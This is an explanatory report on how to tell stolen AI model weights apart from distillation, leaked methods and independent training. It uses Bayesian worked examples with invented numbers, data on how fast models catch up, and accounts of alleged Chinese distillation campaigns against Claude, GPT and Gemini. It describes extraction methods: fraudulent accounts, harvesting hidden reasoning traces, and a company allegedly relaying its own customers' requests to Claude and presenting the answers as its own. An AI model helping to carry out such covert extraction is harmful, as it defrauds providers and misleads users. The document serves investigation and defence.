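# Telling stolen AI model weights apart from distillation, leaked methods and independent training

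## Which explanations compete when a rival's model suddenly improves?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of that file, and it is one possible reason why a company's model might suddenly catch up with a competitor's or start to sound like it. Other possible reasons are that the company trained on the competitor's answers, used the same public data, hired people who knew the competitor's methods, learned those methods through a leak, or improved the model through its own work. Outsiders usually see only the finished model.

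The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it performed about as well as Claude Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. In the interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cited a joint US-UK government assessment that placed K3 closer to six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. He also relayed the White House's explanation for how Moonshot got even that close, which was that it trained K3 with banned American chips in Thailand and data it had obtained illicitly from American AI companies.

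### What a model is, and what a customer sees of it

Training starts from an architecture, the design that fixes how many weights a model has and how they combine. Engineers set the weights to random numbers, called the initialisation, and at this point the model produces gibberish. During pre-training, the model processes enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

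Post-training shifts the same weights further. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), highlights two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate particularly good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts difficult problems itself and is rewarded for each success, which strengthens the strategies that worked. A company can post-train one base model into several products.

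The recipe is the know-how for doing all this: the architecture, the mixture of data, the order of the stages, the settings and the tricks. Companies' recipes overlap heavily. The networking company Cisco, announcing a tool for tracing models' origins, points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. A configuration file describes a model's architecture, but it doesn't show whether the weights came from another model or from separate training. Separate training runs normally start from different random numbers, so their weights differ even when their architectures are identical.

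A derived model is made by changing another model's weights, for example by training it further or by pruning it (removing weights that contribute little). Derived models are common and often made openly, since some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and build on. Cisco mentions Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. The Next Web describes how Chinese researchers from institutions with military links fine-tuned Meta's downloadable Llama 13B on military data to make ChatBIT. Shared weights therefore show that one model descends from another, but whether they were stolen depends on how the developer obtained them.

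When a company keeps its weights private, customers use the model through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. The weights, training data and recipe stay with the provider. Customers see the text of each answer and, with some providers, the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens. Many providers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude models return a coded reference to the raw reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, because the full trace is useful for training a competitor.

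### What has to reach the rival

The explanations differ most clearly in what the rival must obtain from the other company and what it still has to find for itself.

| Explanation | What has to reach the rival | What the rival must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The weight file | Chips to run the model; training data and further computing power only if it wants to change the model |
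| Distillation through an API | The other model's answers, in bulk | A model to train, computing power, the rest of the training data, time |
| Shared public data | Nothing from the other company; both collect the same web pages, books and code | A recipe, computing power, time |
| Hired staff | People, with what they know | Computing power, data, time |
| Leaked recipe | A document or a message | Computing power, data, time, and engineers who can use the recipe |
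| Independent convergence | Nothing | Everything, including the ideas |

Weight theft saves the rival the most. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief who has the file of weights gets the model's capabilities without the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. She put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes copying it out of a company "non-trivial but possible". (At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, a trillion weights fill two terabytes.) The thief still needs hardware to run the model. Anybody may download Kimi K3, but McGuire notes that it runs only on sophisticated AI chips, not on a laptop or desktop computer.

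Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With today's language models, it mostly means prompting the teacher to write training data for the student. Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash series, cheaper and faster models that Google distils from its larger ones. A rival can distil someone else's model through the API, or buy transcripts without holding an account. Anthropic describes Chinese companies buying them from resellers who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

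Toner testified that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of a larger training process but cannot copy a whole model. The student's weights start from its own initialisation, or from a base model its maker already had, and training on the teacher's answers only adjusts them. McGuire, who takes a much harder line on China, agrees that the rival recovers part of the training process and has to carry out the rest itself.

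A training recipe is far smaller than a weight file. Toner observes that the secrets behind a training method often come to a few sentences, perhaps only one, which an intruder could steal from an internal messaging platform. More often, researchers take them along when they change employers. "Hired staff" and "leaked recipe" can therefore give a rival the same knowledge, although a hired researcher can also answer follow-up questions. In both cases, the rival still has to train the model. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, also distinguished three possible targets of theft: the weights, the algorithms or unwritten knowledge of how to train, and the chips.

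Convergence is when separately trained models come to behave alike because they share data, methods or goals. Public data is one cause, and it has its own row in the table because both companies take in outside material, though not from each other. The last row covers convergence that doesn't require shared data, where two teams face the same problem with similar tools and find similar answers. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) gives two examples of home-grown progress. It attributes the efficiency breakthrough of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 primarily to a change in reinforcement learning, and it credits Moonshot itself with its work on agent swarms, in which many AI agents divide up a task.

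More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Moonshot appears in this account both as an accused distiller and as an innovator, and a company can distil a competitor's model, hire some of its engineers and develop good ideas of its own at the same time. Toner told the senators that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation in keeping Chinese companies close behind American ones, and that public information does not show how much distillation contributes.

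One route can also follow another. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim from the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi had picked up traits from Claude, Inkling could inherit some of them even if Thinking Machines had never sent Claude a request. Proof of one route therefore does not rule out another. Logs that show a rival distilling a model, for example, make theft less necessary as an explanation for the rival's progress, but the rival may still have stolen weights.

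### "Theft" as a word for distillation

Public debate makes these explanations harder to keep distinct because it uses "theft" for nearly all of them. Fedasiuk reports that on 21 July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft", and said that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. McGuire called Bessent's phrase "IP theft" accurate, but in the same interview he described the conduct as querying a model hundreds of thousands or millions of times to produce training data. A bill before the House of Representatives is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, but the passage that CNAS quotes from it concerns the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities" through extraction attacks, which requires no copied file.

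News coverage follows the officials in calling distillation theft. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* is about distillation, as is Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Accuses China of Industrial Scale Theft of AI Tech*, which explains the practice. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints about distillation next to the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing trade secrets. According to Toner, much of what the engineer took related to Google's AI chips. The article therefore uses "steal" both for training a model on another model's answers and for taking documents about chips. Desmarais (2026), in *The AI Cold War?*, comes closer to the mechanism by describing attacks that "steal prompt answers", since answers are what distillation takes.

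Anthropic, the company that has complained in most detail, calls distillation itself a legitimate training method. Its September 2026 report considers distillation illicit when somebody secretly and on an industrial scale extracts one model's capabilities and reproduces them in another "without authorization". This definition doesn't require stealing weights, although the campaigns often involve stolen credit cards, login details and API keys, which are used to run the fake accounts. Fedasiuk also distinguishes distillation as a technique from the fraud that some companies commit to obtain a model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, likewise accepted legitimate distillation in his April 2026 memo, while accusing foreign companies of "extracting and copying" American innovations, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American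 AI*.

Other definitions depend on who is doing the distilling. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that ran the same covert campaign would meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's, though the effect on the student model would be identical. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the vocabulary as political, and says Anthropic turned a dispute over accounts and training data into a national security issue and used it to argue for chip export controls.

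None of this settles whether distilling a competitor's model is wrong or legally theft. Toner treats it primarily as a breach of the terms of service, and leaves open whether recreating a competitor's training data could amount to taking trade secrets. Using "theft" for both distillation and copying weights makes it harder to work out where a model came from, because distillation leaves requests in API logs, while copying a weight file need not involve the API at all. An investigator who hears "they stole the model" and doesn't ask which is meant may look in the wrong place.

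### Weighing one explanation against another

The same improvement has been used as evidence for opposite conclusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that people mistake Chinese developers' rapid advances for innovation when those advances depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells the model in question and supports chip export controls. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models as a sign of a regular cycle from distillation to release. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* starts from nearly the same gap but attributes China's progress partly to home-grown talent and inventiveness, noting that more than half of the world's top AI researchers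 took their first degrees in China.

A gap is evidence for distillation only if it is more probable under distillation than under the alternatives. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Wet pavement has a ratio near one between overnight rain and a passing street-cleaning truck, since either would soak it. Wet rooftops are far more probable after rain, so their ratio strongly favours rain.

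Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and coding than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, because skills in science and coding may be easier to extract from a teacher model's answers. A developer with limited resources could also produce it by working on economically useful skills first. CNAS has no doubt that distillation is a serious threat, but it judges the pattern equally consistent with both explanations, which means the likelihood ratio is about one.

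## How far should a sudden gain or a resemblance raise the suspicion of theft?

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, but an investigator looking at a rival's model has at least four to weigh. Bayes' rule extends the comparison to any number of them. The investigator first gives each explanation a prior, which is its probability before the new observation, and then estimates how probable the observation would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying these two numbers gives each explanation a score. Dividing the score by the total of all the scores gives the explanation's new probability:

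P(explanation | observation) = P(observation | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all explanations)

The rule assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but a rival may have both distilled a model and stolen its weights. The example below therefore defines the explanations so that they don't overlap. "Weight theft" covers every rival that copied the weight file, whatever else it did. "Distillation" covers rivals that distilled the model without stealing its weights. "Hired staff or leaked recipe" covers rivals that did neither but obtained the methods. "Convergence" covers all other rivals, including those that only used the same public data.

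### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones. It covers 10,000 cases in which a company wonders how a rival built its model. Theft explains 2% of them, distillation 40%, hired staff or a leaked recipe 20%, and convergence 38%. The table follows the cases through two observations, first a sudden gain in capability and then a resemblance to the company's own model.

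| Explanation | Cases at the start | Chance of a sudden gain | Cases with a gain | Chance of a resemblance | Cases with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.9 | 108 |
| Distillation | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1,400 |
| Hired staff or leaked recipe | 2,000 | 0.4 | 800 | 0.4 | 320 |
| Convergence | 3,800 | 0.3 | 1,140 | 0.2 | 228 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 4,060 | | 2,056 |

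Of the 4,060 rivals with a sudden gain, 120 stole weights, so the probability of theft rises from 2% to about 3%. Of the 2,056 that also show a resemblance, 108 stole weights, or about 5%. Theft is still very unlikely, although its probability has more than doubled. The probability of distillation rises from 40% to 68%. The two observations do little to distinguish theft from distillation, since a gain is only 1.2 times as probable under theft as under distillation, and a resemblance about 1.3 times. Distillation cases outnumber thefts by 20 to one before the two observations and by 13 to one after them.

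Now suppose the investigator finds evidence that has a 0.9 probability of appearing if the weights were stolen and a 0.001 probability under each of the other explanations. A close match between the two weight files might be such evidence, if separate training almost never produces one. About 97 of the 108 thieves would show it, but only about two of the other 1,948 rivals would. The probability of theft therefore rises to about 98%.

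Multiplying the chances this way assumes that the observations are independent within each explanation. Among rivals that distilled, for example, it assumes that those with a sudden gain are no more likely than the rest to resemble the teacher. That is doubtful, because a rival that distilled heavily would probably show both effects. If the chance of a resemblance among distillers with a sudden gain were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the probability of theft given both observations would be 4.4% instead of 5.3%.

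The prior probability of theft matters more. Raising it to 20%, and shrinking the other three priors in proportion, puts the probability of theft at 27% after the gain and 40% after the resemblance. Two people who agree on every fact about the model could therefore disagree about whether theft is a remote possibility or almost as likely as not. The third observation nearly removes that disagreement, because it raises the probability to 99.8% with the higher prior and 98% with the lower one.

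There is better evidence for estimating the prior probability of distillation than that of weight theft. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and argues that companies in such a competitive market would not run campaigns on this scale if they weren't worthwhile. That supports a high prior for distillation by these companies. Weight theft is harder to count because a quietly copied file may never appear in any record, so a prior based only on known thefts will be too low.

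### How common sudden gains are

The calculation also depends on how often models improve suddenly for other reasons, and here there are public data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

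C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together allows comparisons between models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress. When models are this close, an ordinary new release can overtake several competitors at once.

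The research organisation Epoch AI applies the method in its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, at 98 days. The count of 17 overstates how often one company passes another, because Epoch AI treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one inside the margin of error. The lead can also pass between two models from the same company, as it did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Even so, each new leader scored higher than every earlier model on the index, and an unaltered copy of an earlier model could not do that.

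Catching up is common too. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching. The average up to October 2025 was three months. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models, open or not, is also an average, and Epoch AI found that it has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

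Other measures give roughly similar delays. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The delay is longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to an October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Individual cases vary more. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, found that open-weight models took over a year to replicate GPT-4's capability, while DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but did not fully catch up.

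The computing power needed to catch up is also falling quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, tracked the least training computation used to reach each level of capability among models released between 2023 and 2025. Trend lines through the models that set a new low at each level showed the requirement falling by a factor of 16 per year at the median level and about 60 on a weighted average. The paper's overall estimate for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

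Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the benchmark-stitching method, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got 16 times at the median and 44 times on the weighted average, according to the discussion under the full MIRI post. Shah conceded the point but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50, and warns that fitting a line through a handful of models can give absurd results such as 30,000 times a year.

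Even at the lowest of these central estimates, catching up becomes much cheaper within a year. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, a result that takes $100 million of computing today will take $10 million next year at unchanged chip prices. Rivals will also know by then that the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several companies released their own reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training computation. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

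These figures cover gains made by any means, and some of the rivals that caught up had help from distillation, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast a company can catch up unaided. This hardly matters when judging whether weights were stolen, because distillation is itself an alternative explanation to theft. Unless theft was behind a large share of these episodes, sudden gains happen often without it, and another one is weak evidence of theft.

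### Counting one resemblance several times

Suppose the investigator finds ten quirks shared by the rival's model and the company's own, such as favourite phrases, a way of laying out lists and a habit of giving the wrong name when asked what it is. If each quirk is counted as separate evidence, using the table's invented chances for a resemblance, the probability of theft rises from 3% after the gain to about 43%. But the quirks may all come from one batch of the company's transcripts in the rival's training data. In that case the other nine add little to the first, and the correct figure stays close to 5%. It helps to ask how surprising each further quirk would be, given the ones already counted. Separately trained models can also share several quirks because they learned from the same public text.

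An investigator can also count the gain twice through the prior. If they chose 2% as the probability of theft among rivals that have suddenly caught up, that figure already accounts for the gain, and using the gain again as evidence would overstate the probability of theft.

News coverage can also make one piece of evidence look like many. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) relays a post by the White House's Michael Kratsios, who said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Twenty articles quoting that post would still rest on one official's claim, and the claim is about distillation, not copied weights. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated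 by CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown.

### Searching until something matches

A match is weaker evidence of theft when it comes from a long search. Suppose a company checks 20 rivals' models for ten possible traces, each of which has a 1% chance of turning up in a model that owes nothing to the company. Even with no theft, the company should expect about two matches from the 200 comparisons, and if the comparisons are independent, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If it then publishes one match without mentioning the other comparisons, the match will look to readers like a one-in-a-hundred coincidence.

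Running several tests weakens even the strong observation in the worked example. The 0.001 chance of seeing that observation under the other explanations assumes a single test, chosen in advance. An investigator who tries ten such tests on the same suspect and stops at the first match has about a 0.01 chance of finding a match even if no theft occurred. If theft would still produce a match 90% of the time, the probability of theft is then about 83% instead of 98%.

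The standard precautions against false alarms are to name the suspects and the traces before looking, to report the comparisons that found no match, and to repeat any match on prompts that weren't used to find it. An investigator can also set a stricter threshold for each comparison. With 200 comparisons, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to 1% requires a chance of about 0.005% on each.

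### Mistaking a benchmark jump for a capability jump

A model can score higher on a test without becoming more capable. The questions may have leaked into its training data, or the developer may have tuned the model to that kind of question. Either would raise the score suddenly, even if the developer had used nothing from a competitor.

Private benchmarks offer a check because developers haven't seen their questions. *How far behind are open models?*, another analysis from the team that runs WeirdML, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tuning is one possible cause. Another, according to the analysis, is poor hosting, since people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting services to protect the questions, and a badly run service can lower a model's score. Epoch AI also suspects that developers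 of open-weight models tune harder to public tests, but in its newsletter on software progress it expects this to reduce estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

An unaltered copy of a strong model would do as well as the original on questions that neither has seen. A rival model that matches the original on public tests but falls well behind on private ones is therefore unlikely to be an unaltered copy, although it could still have gained some of the publicly tested skills through distillation.

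Kimi K3's progress can look more sudden than it was if measures of different capabilities are compared. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and notes that ten weeks later K3 rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Together, these statements could suggest that a gap of at least six months vanished in ten weeks, but Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, and the joint US-UK assessment still put K3 closer to six months behind on those.

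### When a jump deserves more suspicion

Some gains are much harder to explain without theft. A stolen model needs no further training, unlike one built by any other route, so a thief can suddenly reach a level that its own computing power and past work could not have produced. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and concludes that copied methods and distillation would probably narrow the gap without closing it. Its author guesses, on admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a company needs by a factor of several, and would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

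Suppose, in the worked example, that the rival's resources can't account for the gain, and that the chance of seeing such a gain is 0.5 under theft, 0.05 under distillation, 0.03 under hired staff or a leaked recipe, and 0.02 under convergence. With these invented numbers, the gain alone raises the probability of theft from 2% to about 23%, and the resemblance then raises it to about 33%. That doesn't establish theft, but it is too high to reasonably dismiss.

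DeepSeek's R1 looked like such a case in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the alarm in Washington when R1 seemed to rival o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. The gap in computing was smaller than the headlines suggested. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and a speculative one of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a factor of ten. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, the four months between o1-preview and R1 explain a factor of about two, and distillation could plausibly explain much of the rest. These explanations overlap somewhat, since distillation is one reason the requirement falls. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of harvesting their models' answers, but neither accusation, as Just Security describes it, involved copied weights.

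A sudden gain can also be compared with the company's own earlier progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's K2 Thinking of November 2025 scored 146.1 and its K2.6 of April 2026 scored 151.4, a pace of about one point a month. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. If K3 had matched Fable in July, Moonshot would have gained nearly ten points in under three months, more than three times its earlier pace. However, the margins of error on these scores run to several points, and the claim that K3 performs "competitively" with Fable is Moonshot's own. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) also reports that K3 has 2.7 trillion weights, the most of any available open-weight language model. A larger model trained with more computing power is an ordinary reason for a bigger jump, provided Moonshot had the chips. How surprising the jump is therefore depends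 on how well outsiders can estimate Moonshot's computing budget.

Theft can be worth testing for even when it is unlikely. In the worked example, theft began at 2% and one good test made it the near-certain explanation. If the starting probability had been zero, no test could have raised it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The decision to run a test should also depend on the effort required and what is at stake. A 5% chance that a rival holds a company's most valuable file would justify a good deal of effort. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so Anthropic could start by downloading them and comparing them with its own, which would take little effort.

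## What can a rival copy through an API?

In the worked example, distillation was the most likely explanation for why a rival's model both improved suddenly and resembled the original. There is also plenty of real evidence of distillation, since American companies have counted millions of requests that they trace to Chinese competitors. But the number of requests doesn't show how much a competitor's own model improved, because that depends on what the competitor did with the answers.

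### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation starts with prompts. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that prompts are often the hardest part to obtain today. The distiller sends them to the teacher model, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. A program can check many answers in coding and mathematics. In other subjects, a model can judge the answers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude itself to score and filter training data.

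The number of answers copied for training can be small. In a 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to translate and rework the answers into 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

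The student then trains as in pre-training, except that it learns to predict the teacher's answer, y, to a prompt, x. Minimising the following number, called the loss, makes the teacher's tokens more probable:

loss on text = − Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t of the answer, y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and p_S is the student's probability for a token. The loss would be zero if the student gave each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1.

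The original form of distillation, from 2015, uses more information. The student has to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including those the teacher did not write:

loss on probabilities = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x, y_<t) × log( p_T(v | x, y_<t) ÷ p_S(v | x, y_<t) )

The sum over v covers every token the models can produce, and p_T is the teacher's probability. This loss is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every token at every position.

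Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives "fast" a probability of 0.6, "quick" 0.3 and "rapid" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The teacher writes "fast". The loss on text is then −log 0.2, or about 1.6 (with natural logarithms), and training on it pushes the student's probability for "fast" towards 1, although the teacher would have chosen another word four times in ten. The loss on probabilities is about 0.4, and training on it moves all three probabilities towards the teacher's. If the distiller could collect thousands of answers that reached exactly this point, the three words would turn up in roughly the teacher's proportions, and training on text would lead to the same probabilities. But long answers almost never repeat word for word, so the distiller usually gets one word rather than the whole distribution, and training on text needs more examples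 to get the same result.

API customers can usually train only on the text a model returns, because even a provider that returns probabilities typically limits them to a short list of the likeliest tokens. Matching all the probabilities is also simplest when both models split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't. Lambert wrote in his newsletter that the technical form of distillation is not possible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation (Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, 2026). A company that distils its own model has all the probabilities, as would a thief with the weight file.

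An API can supply more than answers to imitate. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* distinguishes transferring a particular skill, such as coding, from using a strong model as a "data engine" that also writes preference data and checks other models' work. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. But Lambert points out that most of the computing in that stage goes to generating the student's own attempts, and that another model's text cannot replace those attempts.

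### What reasoning traces add

If a prompt asks for 17 × 24, the answer alone, 408, gives the student very little to learn from. A reasoning trace might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, then 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two. Every token of the trace adds a term to the loss on text, and each step is fairly easy to predict from the one before, so the student can learn a procedure that also works for 17 × 26. The difference is much larger for a hard problem, where the trace may be thousands of tokens long and the final answer only a handful.

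OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) warns that extracting a model's hidden reasoning can help others reproduce its capabilities. Lambert thinks the harvested data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. He also suspects that Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning traces to hiding them because it feared distillation. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning because of the same concern.

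A distiller still has options when an API hides the teacher's reasoning traces. It can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. It can also use an open-weight reasoning model as the teacher, since anyone who runs such a model can read its full traces.

### The accusations and the replies

Public suspicion first fell on DeepSeek. When R1 appeared in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, predicted that American companies would act against distillation but did not detail OpenAI's evidence, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models, Just Security reports. Google described one campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation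 attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic has published by far the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had made 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven companies. The daily averages below assume that each count covers the whole period given.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
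|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | about 20,000 |
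| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no total given | | |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to build its own training infrastructure. But SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which a count of its own requests to Claude would miss.

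Anthropic says that many of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude began as requests from Moonshot's own customers. Moonshot allegedly passed these requests to Claude without telling the customers, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. If this is right, an outsider who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could have found a perfect resemblance to Claude because Claude was answering. That result would not be evidence about Kimi's weights or training. Testers can avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own hardware.

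The charge against Alibaba had already become public in June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June and quotes Anthropic calling it the largest known attack of its kind. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was a widely used technique. SenseTime appeared on Anthropic's own list three months later.

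The US government went further than the companies. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. However, some of the models they say DeepSeek's R1 was distilled from came out after R1.

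China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry repeated that American companies distil too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Much of this reply defends distillation itself and does not settle whether the companies used fake accounts. Chinese officials seem to have been slightly more accommodating in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting where they said they were open to acting when distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

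OpenAI's accusation of 30 September involves much smaller numbers. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and by 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026). The 16,000 requests are about a thousandth of Anthropic's February total, so a student model could have learned very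 little from them alone.

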